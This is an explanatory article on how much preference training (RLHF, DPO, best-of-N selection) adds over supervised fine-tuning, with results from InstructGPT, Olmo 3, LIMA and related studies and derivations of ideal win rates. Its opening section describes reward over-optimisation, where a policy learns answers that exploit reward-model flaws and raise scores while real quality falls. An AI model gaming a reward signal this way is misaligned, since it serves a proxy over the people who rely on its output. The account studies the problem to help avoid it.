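The measured gain also depends on how strongly RLHF optimises for the reward model's scores. In the test with progressively weaker KL penalties, those scores kept rising but the summaries eventually got worse, which researchers call reward over-optimisation.

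Every reward model overrates some bad answers. The SFT model may write them so rarely that nobody notices, but the optimal RLHF policy multiplies the SFT model's probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score. As $\beta$ shrinks, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, which may be the ones that the reward model overrates most.

Suppose an SFT model writes an ordinary summary 90% of the time, a good one almost 10% of the time, and a bad one that exploits a flaw in the reward model once in 10,000 times. The reward model scores these 0, 2 and 4, while people would score them 0, 2 and −3.

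| Policy | Good summaries | Flawed summaries | Average score | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 10% | 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Optimum with $\beta = 1$ | 45% | 0.3% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Optimum with $\beta = 0.5$ | 82% | 4% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Optimum with $\beta = 0.25$ | 25% | 75% | 3.5 | −1.7 |

The reward model is a useful guide down to $\beta = 0.5$, but almost nothing in its scores indicates that it stops being one below that value. The worst policy in the table has the highest average score, so a developer who looked only at that score would choose it.

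RLHF moves far enough from the SFT model for this to matter. Stiennon and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 14 nats between their final 6.7-billion-parameter policy and its SFT model, and 18 nats for the smaller one. For comparison, they put the divergence of best-of-N sampling at

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 5.2 nats for the best of 512 samples. Reaching 14 nats in this way would take about 3 million samples per post. The policy therefore ends up writing summaries that the SFT model would practically never produce, and the reward model has seen few examples of such text. One of the over-optimised policies in their test lay 250 nats away.

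A better reward model postpones the problem, but accuracy improves slowly with more data or a larger model. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling its size by about 1.8. A published gain therefore comes from a policy whose training stopped at a favourable point, and finding that point requires human judgements or some other check outside the reward model.

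Later work suggests that the risk of over-optimisation depends on the kind of reward. *Olmo 3* removed the KL penalty from its final stage of reinforcement learning, in which programs check most of the answers, and reported that this caused no over-optimisation. A program that compares a number with the right answer is harder for the policy to exploit than a learned score. *Olmo 3* still found early stopping important in its DPO stage, where the loss ties the policy to a reference.

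### Customers' requests instead of summaries

Summarization is a narrow task, and for two years it was unclear whether the gain would carry over to general requests. In the InstructGPT project, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 mainly on prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's web interface. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked answers for another set of 33,000. The PPO stage used 31,000 prompts without labels. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, or 6 to 36 pairs, so the rankings contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million preference pairs.

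The researchers compared each model with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model because its performance was near the middle. GPT-3 did worst against it, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt of examples. The PPO models did best. InstructGPT beat the SFT model in 73.4% (±2 points) of comparisons.

The project also had two other SFT baselines, which show how much the choice of demonstrations matters. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN, a collection of existing datasets rephrased as instructions, and separately on about as many from T0, a similar collection. They kept the checkpoint of each model with the highest reward-model score. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons against the SFT model trained on the contractors' demonstrations, and the T0 model won 26.8%.

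Replacing the public datasets with 13,000 purpose-made prompts and demonstrations gained 20 to 23 points above an even split, about as much as adding the PPO stage. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the public datasets' emphasis on tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. These made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

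InstructGPT was also compared directly with these models, and it won 78% of comparisons with the FLAN model and 79% with the T0 model. The Bradley–Terry calculation used above would have predicted 87% and 88% from the results against the SFT model. It would therefore have overstated both win rates by about 9 points, so the 67% for the Reddit models may also be too high. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 with the prompt of examples 71% of the time, slightly less often than it beat the SFT model, although the SFT model ranks above the prompted GPT-3. The margins of error overlap, but SFT may have added less to a well-prompted GPT-3 than the ranking suggests.

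Other well-known results from the project compare InstructGPT with GPT-3, so they don't separate the effect of preference training from any effect of SFT. When a task required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3.

PPO also had a cost. It made the model worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. To limit the damage, the researchers added a likelihood term to the RLHF objective:

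$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a document from the pretraining data and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the term. Adding the term greatly reduced the losses and hardly changed the labellers' preferences. InstructGPT is the version with this term, so the best-known early success of RLHF used maximum likelihood throughout RL training, applied to pretraining text instead of demonstrations.

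The labellers' taste is less of a concern than it was in 2019. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. Reward models trained on four-fifths of the labellers predicted those labellers' preferences with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining labellers' preferences with 69.6%.

It is unclear which part of the preference stage produced the improvement. The stage added tens of thousands of new prompts as well as the rankings, and no baseline was fine-tuned on demonstrations for the same prompts or on the top-ranked answers. The test prompts also came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, though not from customers in the training data. The results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

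### DPO, PPO and SFT against one opponent

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on Reddit summaries in 2023. They started with an SFT version of GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters, and separately applied DPO, PPO and further SFT on the chosen summaries, which trains the model to imitate them. GPT-4 then compared the results with the posters' own summaries. At the best temperature for each method, DPO won about 61% of comparisons and PPO 57%. Further SFT on the chosen summaries did not improve significantly on the original SFT model.

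That last result shows that the gain from DPO did not come simply from seeing more good summaries. But the chosen summaries mostly came from earlier SFT models and similar systems, so the model may have had little to gain from imitating them. Imitation might have helped more if much better writers had produced the summaries.

The project's check with human judges gives a direct view of the gap. Every model faced the same opponent, PPO at temperature 0.

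| Model and temperature | Win rate, human judges | Win rate, GPT-4 | Number of human responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 0.25 | 58% | 54% | 272 |
| SFT, 0.25 | 43% | 32% | 122 |
| PPO, 1.0 | 17% | 12% | 199 |

DPO leads SFT by 15 points with the human judges and by 22 with GPT-4. The GPT-4 figures come from the prompt that asked for concise summaries, which the researchers chose because it brought GPT-4's judgments closer to people's overall. Even with that prompt, relying on GPT-4 alone would have overstated the benefit of preference training over SFT by almost half.

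The human figures are imprecise. With 272 and 122 responses, the 15-point lead has a margin of error of about 11 points either way from chance alone. If SFT won 43% of the time against PPO, then PPO won a surprisingly low 57%, with a margin of about 9 points. That lead is too small to show that PPO was better than the SFT model it started from, whereas InstructGPT beat its SFT model 73% of the time. The PPO model may have been poor, because both its policy and its reward model came from a much smaller effort than OpenAI's.

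The last row of the table shows that decoding temperature can greatly change win rates. PPO sampled at temperature 1 won only 17% of comparisons against the same network at temperature 0. That is 33 points below the 50% expected if temperature made no difference, and more than twice the human-judged gap between DPO and SFT.

In the dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used 170,000 conversations from the AI company Anthropic, each ending in a preference pair. Their SFT model was trained on the chosen answers. Among the methods that needed little compute, only DPO produced answers that GPT-4 preferred to the chosen answers in the test set. It did about as well as sampling 128 answers from the SFT model and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. The SFT model could therefore already produce answers of that quality, but only rarely, and it took a reward model to find them.

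The comparison with RLHF is weaker here. The researchers tested a public PPO model trained on the same conversations and found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia-2.8B. This suggests that the training run failed, rather than that PPO can't do better. They used best-of-128 as a stand-in for what good RLHF might achieve.

### Scores for each stage in recent open models

Since then, several open projects have published the model after each training stage, so anyone can measure how much preference training adds to SFT. The Allen Institute for AI did this in 2024 with Tülu 3, which was trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) adopted its practices and released the data for all three stages. Both projects created preference pairs by having a language model judge answers from a varied pool of models,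 whereas OpenAI had used human judges.

*Olmo 3* built its preference pairs without judging the answers. For each prompt, the team used an answer from Qwen3 32B as the chosen one and an answer from the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected one, assuming that the larger model's answer is usually better. Earlier projects used preference training mainly to produce answers that people liked more, while this team wanted to improve reasoning.

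The SFT baseline is also much stronger than those of 2020 to 2023. The team trained it for two epochs on about 2.3 million examples, most with long worked reasoning by strong models. They also searched over learning rates and merged the weights of two good checkpoints. The next table shows the scores of the "Think" models, which reason at length before they answer, and how much DPO changed them.

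| Kind of task | Test | 32B after SFT | Change with DPO | 7B after SFT | Change with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH | 95.6 | +0.3 | 94.4 | −2.0 |
| | AIME 2024 | 73.5 | +2.5 | 69.6 | +5.0 |
| | AIME 2025 | 66.2 | +4.5 | 57.6 | +5.1 |
| | OMEGA | 43.1 | +2.1 | 37.8 | +2.7 |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard | 88.8 | +0.3 | 84.1 | −0.4 |
| | ZebraLogic | 70.5 | +4.0 | 57.9 | +2.7 |
| | AGI Eval | 85.9 | +1.9 | 77.2 | +1.9 |
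| Programming | HumanEvalPlus | 90.0 | +1.6 | 88.2 | +3.2 |
| | MBPP+ | 66.7 | +0.5 | 63.2 | −0.2 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 75.8 | +6.1 | 67.8 | +7.3 |
| Exact instructions | IFEval | 83.9 | −3.3 | 77.9 | −2.0 |
| | IFBench | 37.0 | −2.6 | 30.0 | −1.7 |
| Knowledge | MMLU | 85.3 | −0.1 | 74.9 | −0.1 |
| | PopQA | 33.1 | +3.9 | 20.8 | +3.9 |
| | GPQA | 55.7 | +1.9 | 45.8 | +2.8 |
| Conversation | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 69.1 | +9.5 | 43.9 | +6.7 |
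| Safety | Average of several tests | 64.8 | +0.5 | 65.8 | +1.9 |

Averaged over all 17 rows, DPO added about 2 points at either model size. The largest gain was for the larger model on AlpacaEval 2, the only test here in which a judge compares open-ended answers. The early projects relied on this kind of evaluation, so a reader who knows only their results would expect too much on other tests. Even the AlpacaEval gains look modest by the standards of 2022. By the same rough conversion as before, the two gains correspond to win rates of about 62% and 57% over the SFT model, compared with 73% for InstructGPT. The judge, labels and prompts all differ, but a stronger SFT model probably leaves less to gain.

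In mathematics and programming, the largest gains were on AIME and LiveCodeBench. Gains were smaller on OMEGA and MBPP+, the benchmarks in each field where the SFT models had scored lowest. The SFT models had already nearly solved MATH, where DPO raised scores only slightly or lowered them. According to the team, the gains on AIME go beyond making the usual answer more reliable, because the chance that at least one of several attempts is correct also rose. Scores on PopQA, which asks about obscure facts, rose by 3.9 points at both sizes. This agrees with the earlier finding that the 7-billion-parameter DPO checkpoint wrote better-supported biographies than the SFT checkpoint.

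DPO made both models worse at following exact instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The choice of teacher doesn't explain this, since Qwen3 32B scores 87.4 on IFEval, well above either SFT model. The two answers in each preference pair may differ too little in how well they follow such instructions to teach the skill. The larger model's answer is better in many ways, and obeying a word limit is a small part of the difference.

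The rise of 1.9 points on GPQA in the table could be chance, but the changes on AlpacaEval and LiveCodeBench are far too large for that. The team ran the tests repeatedly on 14 models and found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points for GPQA, 1.2 for AlpacaEval, 0.9 for IFEval, and less than 0.6 for the other tests they list. These repeated runs don't show how much the scores would vary if the team retrained the models. The team also used this set of tests to choose the learning rates of both stages and the amount of data for DPO, so the scores of both stages are somewhat inflated.

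Reinforcement learning, the third stage, undid some of these changes. In the first release of the 32-billion-parameter model, it raised IFEval from 80.6 to 89.0, well above the SFT model, and lowered PopQA from 37.0 to 31.9, slightly below the SFT model. The team later continued this training for about three times as many steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. IFEval rose further, to 93.8, but AlpacaEval fell to 69.1, its score after SFT, so the finished model kept none of the gain in conversation from preference training.

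The team tested whether the preference stage is worth having when reinforcement learning follows it. They used the 7-billion-parameter model and ten tests, with a single run of each.

| Training | Average of ten tests | IFEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 | 45.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 48.6 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 82.8 | 42.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 82.3 | 50.2 |

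DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 points with it, so the gains from the two stages are mostly additive. But a third of the 2.2-point gain comes from GPQA, the noisiest test in the set. On the other nine tests, the model trained with DPO led by 1.6 points.

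## Would more or better demonstrations close the gap?

A preference-trained model has usually received more data and more human labour than its SFT baseline. In the InstructGPT project, for example, the SFT model did not benefit from the labellers' work on the rankings. A sceptic could therefore argue that OpenAI's result shows only that more data and labour help. A fair test would give both methods the same budget, but Stiennon and colleagues considered this too expensive in 2020.

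OpenAI ran such a test a year later. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes a system that splits a book into passages, summarises each one, and then summarises the summaries. The same trained labellers wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons, so neither method had the advantage of better labellers. The researchers tested a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model on passages from the openings of books.

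| Total labels | SFT only | SFT, then RLHF | Better summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 demonstrations | 5,000 demonstrations, 5,000 comparisons | About equal |
| 20,000 | 20,000 demonstrations | 10,000 demonstrations, 10,000 comparisons | RLHF |

RLHF did this well even though a comparison carries far less information than a demonstration. Comparisons were also quicker to make, taking about 1.8 minutes each, because labellers read a passage once and then compared three summaries of it. A demonstration took about 6.5 minutes, including 2.5 minutes to read the passage. At those rates, the 20,000 demonstrations would have taken about 2,170 hours and the winning mixture about 1,380.

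The SFT models may have been weaker than necessary, since they trained for a single epoch. But the researchers looked for the best sampling temperature for them, and the result is good evidence against the sceptic, at least for summaries.

### Splitting a fixed budget

*Balancing the Budget* studies how a developer should divide a budget between demonstrations and preference pairs. It reports more than 1,000 training runs, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with checks on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each run started from a pretrained model and applied SFT, then DPO. The researchers treated prompts as free and at first priced demonstrations and preference pairs equally, so a budget is a number of examples. They tried budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples and spent 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of each on demonstrations.

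| Task | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | The posters' own summaries | Comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues | Win rate against the posters' summaries |
| Helpful answers | The best-rated answers in two public datasets | The best- and worst-rated answers | Win rate against reference answers |
| Exact instructions | Tülu 3 data | Tülu 3 data | IFEval |
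| School mathematics | Correct solutions by GPT-4o | A Llama model's solutions, scored by GPT-4o | GSM8K |

With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With more examples, the best share of preference pairs rose, often to three pairs for each demonstration. The split could matter more than the total number of examples. On every task except following exact instructions, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did about as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. In mathematics, though, even the best split improved only modestly on SFT alone.

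The researchers then varied the prices. With GPT-4o, each mathematics demonstration cost $0.0023 and each preference judgement cost $0.0011, a ratio of about 2 to 1. For human work, they combined published figures of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written example and $0.67 for a comparison. They describe the ratio as between 2 to 1 and 1 to 1, but these figures give between 1.5 to 1 and 0.75 to 1. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated the $0.67 from Google's list price of $0.11 per 50 words, for 304 words of text, and left out the cost of training annotators.

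Simulations on mathematics and exact instructions covered price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. After some initial SFT, money was generally better spent on preference pairs than on more demonstrations, unless a demonstration cost far less than a judgement.

Some details of the design favour one method over the other. The summarisation result has the same weakness as the 2020 experiment, because the demonstrations and the comparisons come from different people. Two other details favour SFT instead. The "demonstrations" of helpful answers are the best of several rated answers, but their price doesn't include the rating. The number of training steps also favours SFT at small budgets. With 100 examples, a batch size of 16 and two epochs, a model gets about a dozen updates, and DPO's learning rate was a tenth of SFT's, so DPO may have had too little training to show an effect.

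### Why DPO needs some demonstrations first

Applying DPO directly to a pretrained model gave poor results, which *Balancing the Budget* calls the cold-start problem. The smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. The larger ones eventually improved at summarizing and following exact instructions, but improved only modestly at mathematics. Spending under 10% of the budget on demonstrations before DPO raised results on tests such as GSM8K by 15% to 20%.

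One GSM8K problem shows the difference. A pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The untuned Llama model answered $200 without showing any steps. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it wrote numbered steps but soon began repeating the same meaningless sum. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, it laid out the steps properly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and then 9,000 pairs got the right answer.

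The researchers' explanation is that DPO penalises moving away from the reference policy, here the pretrained model, which rarely reasons in steps. After a little SFT, the reference policy already writes in steps, so DPO can improve them without moving far. But lowering $\beta$, which weakens the penalty, helped only slightly, so the penalty is probably not the whole cause.

The DPO loss suggests another reason. Suppose both answers in a pair open with the same tokens $s$, such as "Step 1:", and continue with $u_w$ in the chosen answer and $u_l$ in the rejected one. Then

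$$\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(u_w \mid x, s) - \log \pi_\theta(u_l \mid x, s)$$

The probability of the shared opening cancels out, so DPO doesn't directly train the model to start with "Step 1:". SFT does, and its gradient is largest when that opening is improbable. Many of the mathematics pairs probably shared an opening, because the Llama model that wrote them had already been fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations. (The budget for the runs without SFT doesn't include those demonstrations.) The pretrained model's usual one-line answers would then be rare among the rejected answers too, so little in the data would directly train the model to avoid them.

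### When the pairs contain nothing new

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* removes the extra labour by building preference pairs from existing labels. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. In each pair, the correct label is the chosen answer and the wrong label is the rejected one, so the pairs contain no information that the 283,011 labelled examples lack.

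| Training | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

DPO added 0.18 points to the best SFT model, and the researchers ran each setting only once. The result is unsurprising because the two losses are nearly the same here. The cross-entropy loss is $-\log \sigma(z_w - z_l)$, where $z_w$ and $z_l$ are the model's scores for the right and wrong labels. The DPO loss, which this study writes without a reference policy, is $-\log \sigma(\beta(z_w - z_l))$, with $\beta = 0.2$. This similarity also explains why DPO worked without any SFT, unlike in the mathematics experiments.

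More labelled examples made a much larger difference. In a separate comparison, accuracy rose from 78.7% with 2,830 examples to 83.9% with 28,300 and 88.7% with 283,000.

The other task was to continue Shakespeare's sonnets after the first three lines. The chosen answer was Shakespeare's continuation and the rejected one was the model's own. With 65 or 97 pairs, DPO raised a score for overlap with the original text by 0.2 to 0.3 points, from about 42. That gain is similar to the standard deviation of the SFT model's score across random seeds, which was 0.28. With 325 pairs drawn from only 65 sonnets, DPO did not improve the score.

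These results are weak evidence about assistants, because GPT-2 couldn't keep up a sonnet's rhyme or argument, nobody judged which poems were better, and the overlap score measures the same imitation that SFT trains. The researchers suggest that preference training may need larger models and more data. Their results do support the narrower conclusion that DPO adds little to a well-trained SFT model when the pairs only repeat what the demonstrations already contain.

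### A thousand good demonstrations

A developer could also put more effort into the quality of each demonstration. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Meta took this to an extreme in *LIMA*, fine-tuning LLaMa 65B on 1,000 examples with no preference training. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves in a uniform style, and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems.

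Human annotators judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than LLaMa 65B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from Alpaca.

The comparison with DaVinci003 can't isolate the effect of the training method, because the two systems started from different pretrained models and the project did not apply RLHF to LLaMa 65B. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed at the time that good demonstrations could replace RLHF. The percentages also include ties. One group of the researchers wrote 230 of the test prompts, and it had been in contact with the group that wrote the training examples.

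In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering the Stack Exchange answers used for training by quality and style raised ChatGPT's average grade for the model's responses by 0.5 on a six-point scale. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples gave no improvement. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the quality of the answers and the variety of the prompts matter more than quantity. They also acknowledged that such examples take great effort to write and that LIMA was less robust than commercial products.

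The plateau depended on the test. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on either LIMA's 1,000 examples or 1,000 examples of the task being tested, then measured both accuracy and which model's answers GPT-4o preferred.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Preferred, LIMA data | Preferred, task data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
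| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions needing several steps (SubQA) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In mathematics, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong 85% of the time, apparently because it answered in the style of a chatbot. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more. Accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, so each further gain took a larger increase in data. A helpfulness test graded by ChatGPT could easily have failed to show this improvement.

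A small dataset doesn't need human curators either. According to *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (2024), 1,000 examples selected by an automatic method matched or outperformed LIMA's, and 10,000 did better still.

More recently, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the two sides in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* by measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task. They define this as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to the model's weights, counting any training data or added parameters as part of the program. Nobody can compute this length exactly, but any program that reaches the score sets an upper limit. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough to make a pretrained model perform strongly, but getting the best performance the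 researchers could from a pretrained model typically took megabytes or even gigabytes. A small dataset can therefore improve a model a lot and still leave a gap that only much more data will close.

### Demonstrations from stronger models

Recent open projects often use stronger models to write their demonstrations, which makes large, high-quality datasets affordable. Olmo 3 is one example, and DPO added little on average to its large SFT stage. Careful filtering can also help, as it did for the biographies in Becker and colleagues' experiment. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), which covers more than 300 experiments with methods that train only a small part of a model, reports cases where SFT outperformed preference training.

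These results show that good demonstrations can remove much of the advantage of preference training, and sometimes all of it on a particular measure. But a strong teacher doesn't guarantee this, since further SFT on answers by Qwen3 32B made the Olmo model worse. The developer of the strongest model also has no stronger model to imitate, so it has to find better answers another way.

### When judging is cheaper than writing

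Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) argues that people can supply that improvement by judging answers. Many on the team initially preferred demonstrations because each contains more information, but they found reinforcement learning highly effective for its cost and time. They argue that the skill of the best annotators limits a model trained on demonstrations, whereas people can still choose between two answers that are both better than they could write. The team is describing its experience and did not test the claim at equal cost.

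The times from the book project allow a rough cost estimate. A developer with $25,000 who pays labellers $25 an hour for either kind of work can buy 1,000 hours. If prompts and the model's own answers are free, a demonstration costs $2.71 and a comparison $0.75.

| Share of money spent on demonstrations | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,231 | 0 |
| 50% | 4,615 | 16,667 |
| 10% | 923 | 30,000 |

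At these prices, the developer should buy more comparisons as long as each one improves the model more than 28% as much as another demonstration would. In the book project, adding 5,000 comparisons to 5,000 demonstrations helped about as much as adding 5,000 more demonstrations. The equal split should therefore beat spending everything on demonstrations, if that result carries over to the developer's task. The last row might be better still, but the project did not test such a small share of demonstrations.

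Comparisons save less time over demonstrations when the material takes longer to understand. Labellers in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and just over one more hour to write a summary. Someone comparing two summaries would still have to read the book, so a single comparison would take nearly as long as a demonstration. The project avoided this by having labellers work on short passages and compare several summaries of each. A labeller can also save time by not checking the answers, but may then prefer the wrong one, as GPT-4o did on GSM8K.

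## How far can training on the preferred answers alone go?

A developer who has bought comparisons can skip preference methods and run SFT on the chosen answers. *Preference learning made easy*, by Lily Zhang and Rajesh Ranganath of New York University, gives an exact formula for how much this can improve a model. The formula holds when both answers in every pair come from the model about to be trained.

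### The formula

For a given prompt, let $p(y)$ be the starting model's probability of answer $y$, and let $h(y)$ be the chance that $y$ beats another answer drawn at random from the same model:

$$h(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

The average of $h$ over the model's own answers is one half, because the two answers in a pair are drawn in the same way and exactly one of them wins. A pair has $y$ as its chosen answer if $y$ came first and won, or came second and won. Each of these has probability $p(y)h(y)$, so the chosen answers follow the distribution

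$$p_{\text{chosen}}(y) = 2\,p(y)\,h(y)$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, SFT would reproduce this distribution exactly. The trained model's win rate over the starting model is then the average of $h$ under $p_{\text{chosen}}$:

$$W = \sum_y 2\,p(y)\,h(y)\cdot h(y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}_p[h^2] = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}_p(h)$$

The last step uses the fact that the mean of a square is the variance plus the square of the mean, which is one quarter here. With many prompts, we average the variance over them. The gain thus depends on how much the model's answers to the same prompt differ in quality, and it is zero if they are all equally good.

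Suppose the starting model writes four summaries of the beach post equally often, and labellers always agree on their order. The best one beats the other three and ties with itself, which counts as half a win, so its $h$ is 3.5 out of 4.

| Summary | Probability at the start | $h$ | Probability after SFT on chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.4375 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.3125 |
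| Third | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| Worst | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

The trained model wins 0.656 of comparisons with the starting model. A model that always wrote the best summary would win 0.875. SFT falls short because it only multiplies each probability by $2h$, which makes the best summary 1.4 times as likely as the second. Maximising the win rate directly, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta = 0.1$, would make the best summary 12 times as likely as the second and raise the win rate to 0.853. As $\beta$ shrinks, that method's win rate approaches 0.875, whereas SFT on chosen answers has no setting that would raise its win rate that far.

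### Why two thirds is the limit

With $K$ equally likely answers in a strict order, the win rate is

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{6}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K^2}\right)$$

which approaches two thirds as $K$ grows. No other pattern of preferences can do better. To see why, draw three answers from the starting model and compare each with the other two. At most one of them can beat both of the others, so the chance that any given one does is at most a third. That chance equals $\mathbb{E}_p[h^2]$, and the win rate is twice as large.

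Disagreement among labellers lowers the limit. If each labeller is correct 85% of the time, two labellers would agree on about 75% of pairs, which is close to the agreement in OpenAI's Reddit project. The best possible win rate is then 62% with a perfect judge and 58% with a judge who errs as often as the labellers. Circular preferences can remove the gain. If A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, and the model writes all three equally often, then $h$ is one half for each and SFT on chosen answers changes nothing.

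If a preference method trains on pairs of the starting model's own answers and then beats that model in more than two thirds of comparisons, it has done better than one round of SFT on the chosen answers could. InstructGPT beat its SFT model 73% of the time, but its labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which allows stricter selection than choosing between two.

### Stricter selection

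The chosen answer of a pair is the better of two samples. Best-of-N selection takes the best of more, and the developer can then fine-tune on the winners. If answers have a strict order, the ideal win rate is easy to find. Draw $N$ answers and one more from the starting model. Each of the $N+1$ is equally likely to be the best, so the extra one beats the selected one with probability $1/(N+1)$, and the selected one wins with probability

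$$W_N = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

For $N = 2$ this is again two thirds. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) prove the formula in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* for a model that almost never produces two answers with the same score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is an upper limit when answers repeat. With the four summaries above, for example, best-of-4 has a win rate of 0.779, not the formula's 0.8. The paper also shows that $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which OpenAI used in 2020 for the KL divergence of best-of-N, is an upper limit on the true value.

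Gui and colleagues compared best-of-N with the best possible policy at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The difference in win rate is largest at $N = 2$, where it is still under one percentage point. In the ideal case, SFT on chosen answers produces the best-of-2 policy, so no policy at the same KL divergence could win much more often. But that divergence is only 0.19 nats, and staying so close to the starting model limits the win rate SFT can reach.

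*Preference learning made easy* extends the result to any rule for selecting training data. If $a(y)$ is the chance that the rule keeps answer $y$, the ideal win rate is

$$W = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_p(a, h)}{\mathbb{E}_p[a]}$$

The gain is large when the rule keeps few answers and those answers win comparisons. A rule that keeps the top tenth of the answers to each prompt would ideally give a 95% win rate. Best-of-10 also keeps a tenth of the samples but gives 91%, because a batch of ten sometimes contains no very good answer and sometimes several.

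A reward model usually does the selecting, and it makes mistakes. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that these mistakes can lower the win rate by at most $N$ times the reward model's error on pairs, because best-of-N makes no answer more than $N$ times as likely as it was. If the reward model misorders 1% of the starting model's pairs, best-of-9 is guaranteed to win at least 81% of comparisons, but best-of-32 is guaranteed only 65%. These are worst-case figures. If the reward model misorders a quarter of pairs, the bound guarantees nothing useful, though selection may still help a good deal.

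### Repeating the selection

A developer can also select mildly several times. After the first round of SFT, the trained model writes new pairs, labellers judge them, and SFT continues on the new chosen answers. Each of these is the better of two answers that were already, in effect, the better of two. Two rounds therefore have the same target as best-of-4, three rounds the same as best-of-8, and $k$ rounds give

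$$W = \frac{2^k}{2^k+1}$$

The following figures are ideal-case arithmetic. They assume error-free labels, unlimited data and a network that fits each target exactly.

| Rounds | Equivalent selection | Win rate over the start, many ranked answers | Win rate over the start, the four summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 2 | 2/3 (67%) | 65.6% |
| 2 | Best of 4 | 4/5 (80%) | 77.9% |
| 3 | Best of 8 | 8/9 (89%) | 84.9% |
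| No limit | Always the best | 100% | 87.5% |

Three rounds take six samples and three comparisons per prompt, while finding the best of eight answers in one round takes eight samples and seven comparisons. Repetition needs fewer of both because each round starts from a better model. As with the RLHF optimum, though, the final model cannot produce an answer that the starting model had no chance of writing, unless it generalises beyond its data.

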